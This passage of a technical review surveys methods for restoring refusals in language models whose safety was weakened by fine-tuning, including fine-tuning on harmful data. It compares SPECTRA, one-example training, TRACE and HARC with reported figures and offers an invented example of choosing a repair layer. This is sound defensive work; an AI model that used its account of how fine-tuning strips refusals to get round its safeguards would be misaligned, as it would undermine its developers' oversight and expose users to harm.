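The refusal signal at layer 13 had weakened. On harmful prompts, the attention and MLP blocks there wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than in the original model. Almost all of that loss came from altered input from earlier layers rather than changes to the layer's own weights.

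SPECTRA repaired a model at layer 13, even though fine-tuning had hardly damaged that layer and restoring its original weights would have recovered almost nothing. Similarly, pasting in the output of 17 undamaged attention heads restored safe medical advice. The SPECTRA result supports using activations to choose where to repair a model.

### Repairs without a located site

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, January 2026) describes a much simpler repair. The researchers trained a damaged model for ten more passes on a single example, a refusal of the request "How can I bypass system security checks?" They didn't select layers or neurons.

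In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmless training on summarizing conversations had raised the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 1.5% to 30.9%. Patching with one example lowered it to zero, and the summarization score stayed at 71.3. When the model had instead been trained on 100 harmful examples, the patch lowered the share from 95.5% to zero. Mistral and Qwen models returned to about their original levels or slightly below. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 12.4% to zero with ten examples, the minimum its training service accepts, and lost almost no ability.

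With a general refusal as the example, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered at most 0.3% of harmful prompts, but with an example about malware it answered 16.4%. The researchers attribute the method's success to the gradient of a refusal, the direction in which training on it changes the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 largest patterns in each matrix's gradient accounted for 92% of its squared size on average, and different refusals produced similar patterns in every layer. If this explanation is right, the correction needs only a few directions in each matrix but isn't confined to a few layers.

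One-example training did much less well in later tests. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, July 2026) applied it to models damaged by training all their weights on harmful data. After the repair, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 100%, 67% or 13% of harmful prompts, depending on which harmful data had been used, and Qwen3.5-9B to 36%, 53% or 2%. The two teams used different test prompts and judges, and they may have damaged the models to different degrees. An engineer could still try a single example first, since it takes only minutes.

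TRACE is a LoRA adapter that a company prepares in advance. Training alternates between two steps. The first step trains the base model on a small batch of harmful and ordinary examples, which damages its safety a little more each time. The second step keeps the base model fixed and trains the adapter to restore refusals and preserve ordinary answers. The adapter is therefore trained on increasingly damaged models. The company then adds it to every customer's fine-tuned version of that base model.

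On the three purely harmful datasets, the share of safe answers rose from at most 18% to 100% for both models. When the customer's data mixed harmful and useful examples, TRACE produced between 94% and 100% safe answers and changed task accuracy by at most 1.7 points. These percentages measure how many answers were rated safe, not how many were refusals. The main results, like those of the one-example study, don't include over-refusal, so either repair might have made the models too cautious about borderline requests.

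*HARC*, also from July 2026, uses a map of directions but doesn't choose particular components to edit. It fine-tunes the model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions move together while the model reads a request and while it writes an answer. The researchers included the answer because they found a model can recognize harm in its own text after missing it in the request. In the earlier equation $r = gs + b$, this repair would increase $g$.

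They tested the two directions across five model families and two model sizes, and compared HARC with six other safety methods. They report that HARC had the best balance of robustness, ability and usability, with no increase in over-refusal. This makes HARC a promising repair for a model that still recognizes harm, but comparing it with other methods doesn't show whether those two directions were the best ones to train.

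Another proposal, from 2025, is to train models so that safety depends on more attention heads and losing a few matters less. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, disabling one head weakened safety considerably. For a model like that, spreading refusal across more heads could be more useful than strengthening the head that a search finds.

### Testing whether localization chose well

The table compares the main experiments on the four targeted patches.

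| Patch | Control for the choice of site | Over-refusal | Trained further after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-ΔΘ | Lowest-ranked channels, in two models | 1.0–10.6% | No |
| NLSR | Random neurons | Not measured | No |
| SN-Tune | Random neurons, but only for switching off | Not in main results | Yes, on GSM8K |
| SPECTRA | One neighbouring layer, in one model | Changed by −0.8 to +1.3 points | No |

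None of the four teams tried its patch at different places across the network. An invented example shows what doing so could add. Suppose a researcher uses a localization method to score four layers, makes the same kind of repair at each one, and measures the gain, meaning the increase in the share of harmful prompts refused.

| Layer | Localization score | Repair gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.9 | 0.40 |
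| B | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The correlation between score and gain is about −0.09. Choosing the layer with the top score yields a gain of 0.40, compared with an average of 0.50 for a layer picked at random and 0.70 for the best layer. A researcher who repaired only layer A would see refusals rise by 40 percentage points and might conclude that localization had worked.

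Four layers are far too few for a real test. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around a correlation of −0.09 runs from about −0.97 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with localization being an excellent guide to repair or a terrible one. With 32 layers, the interval would narrow to between −0.43 and 0.27. Even that is too narrow, because neighbouring layers tend to behave alike, so they aren't fully independent tests. Repeating the sweep in several models, and after several kinds of damage, would help more than dividing one model into smaller parts.

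The researcher also needs separate prompts for choosing the best layer and for measuring its gain. Suppose that repairing any one of 32 layers restores refusal on half of harmful prompts, up from none, and that the researcher tests each layer on 50 prompts. Sampling error would typically shift each measured gain by about 7 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the highest measured gain would average about 65 points, even though all the layers were equally good. On new prompts, the chosen layer's gain would average about 50 points.

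After a full sweep of the layers, the researcher already knows which one worked best in that model and doesn't need localization. Localization is useful if it lets the next engineer skip or shorten the sweep, as small trial edits might. The most practical test is therefore whether localization scores computed in a new model pick a better layer than chance does, and a better one than the layer that worked best in previous models.

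The controls also have to match the patch in the size of the change and in tuning effort. The NLSR control probably doesn't match in size, and the C-ΔΘ control doesn't match in tuning effort. At each site, the researcher should also count refusals of harmless prompts, including ones that resemble harmful requests.

Tests need prompts about new kinds of harm because a patch may work only on the categories used to build it. It may also fail in new languages. Zhao and colleagues searched for safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and the sets for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. They conclude that safety doesn't carry over between languages. The small overlap doesn't prove that, since different neurons can write to a shared direction, as the harm signals in Sarvam-30B suggest. But it is a good reason to test a patch built from English prompts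 in every language the customer uses.

Lee and colleagues drew up five checks for defences based on localization, after seeing both frozen layers and the removal of weight-change patterns fail under stronger training:

1. Test the defence against someone who knows how it works. For accidental damage, the equivalent is to vary the ordinary training settings, since these alone weakened one of their repairs.
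2. Report the range over which it works. For freezing, a single result at five or at 100 harmful examples would have misled.
3. Count refusals of harmless prompts.
4. Compare it with a matched control. Against attackers who had adapted to the defence, removing the part of the weight change that looked unsafe did no better than shrinking the whole change to the same size.
5. Give the defender a way to notice failure, which their own warning score seldom did.

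These checks cover robustness better than they cover the choice of site. A patch could pass all five and still be at a worse layer than one nobody tried, because a matched control tests only one other site. A sweep across sites would address that, but it wouldn't show whether the best patch will survive the customer's next training run. Of the four targeted patches, only SN-Tune was tested after further training, and it lost most of its benefit. A company that controls every fine-tune could avoid the problem by reapplying its patch each time, as TRACE is designed to allow.

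### Reasons to use a targeted patch anyway

A targeted patch can be worth using even if another site would have worked equally well. SPECTRA alters at most two matrices in one layer, and a reviewer with the refusal direction, the projection and $\alpha$ can recompute the change exactly. If the patch causes problems, the engineer can subtract it without affecting the rest of the customer's training. TRACE's adapter is just as easy to remove, but its weights were learned in training, so a reviewer can't derive them from a short formula.

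Some evidence suggests that restricted patches also do less side damage. In C-ΔΘ's comparison, editing the whole network caused over-refusal above 10% in about half of the 30 combinations of model and category, while the restricted edit did so in one. SPECTRA raised over-refusal by 0.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for an earlier method that also writes refusal into the weights. Both comparisons favour the restricted patches, but they test complete methods, so the benefit may come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones.

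For the Alpaca model, the engineer could start with one-example training as a baseline, since it worked on another version of the same Llama model trained on harmless data. The engineer could then try a SPECTRA patch at the layer with the best refusal direction, and at several other layers, to see whether a smaller change restores as many refusals.
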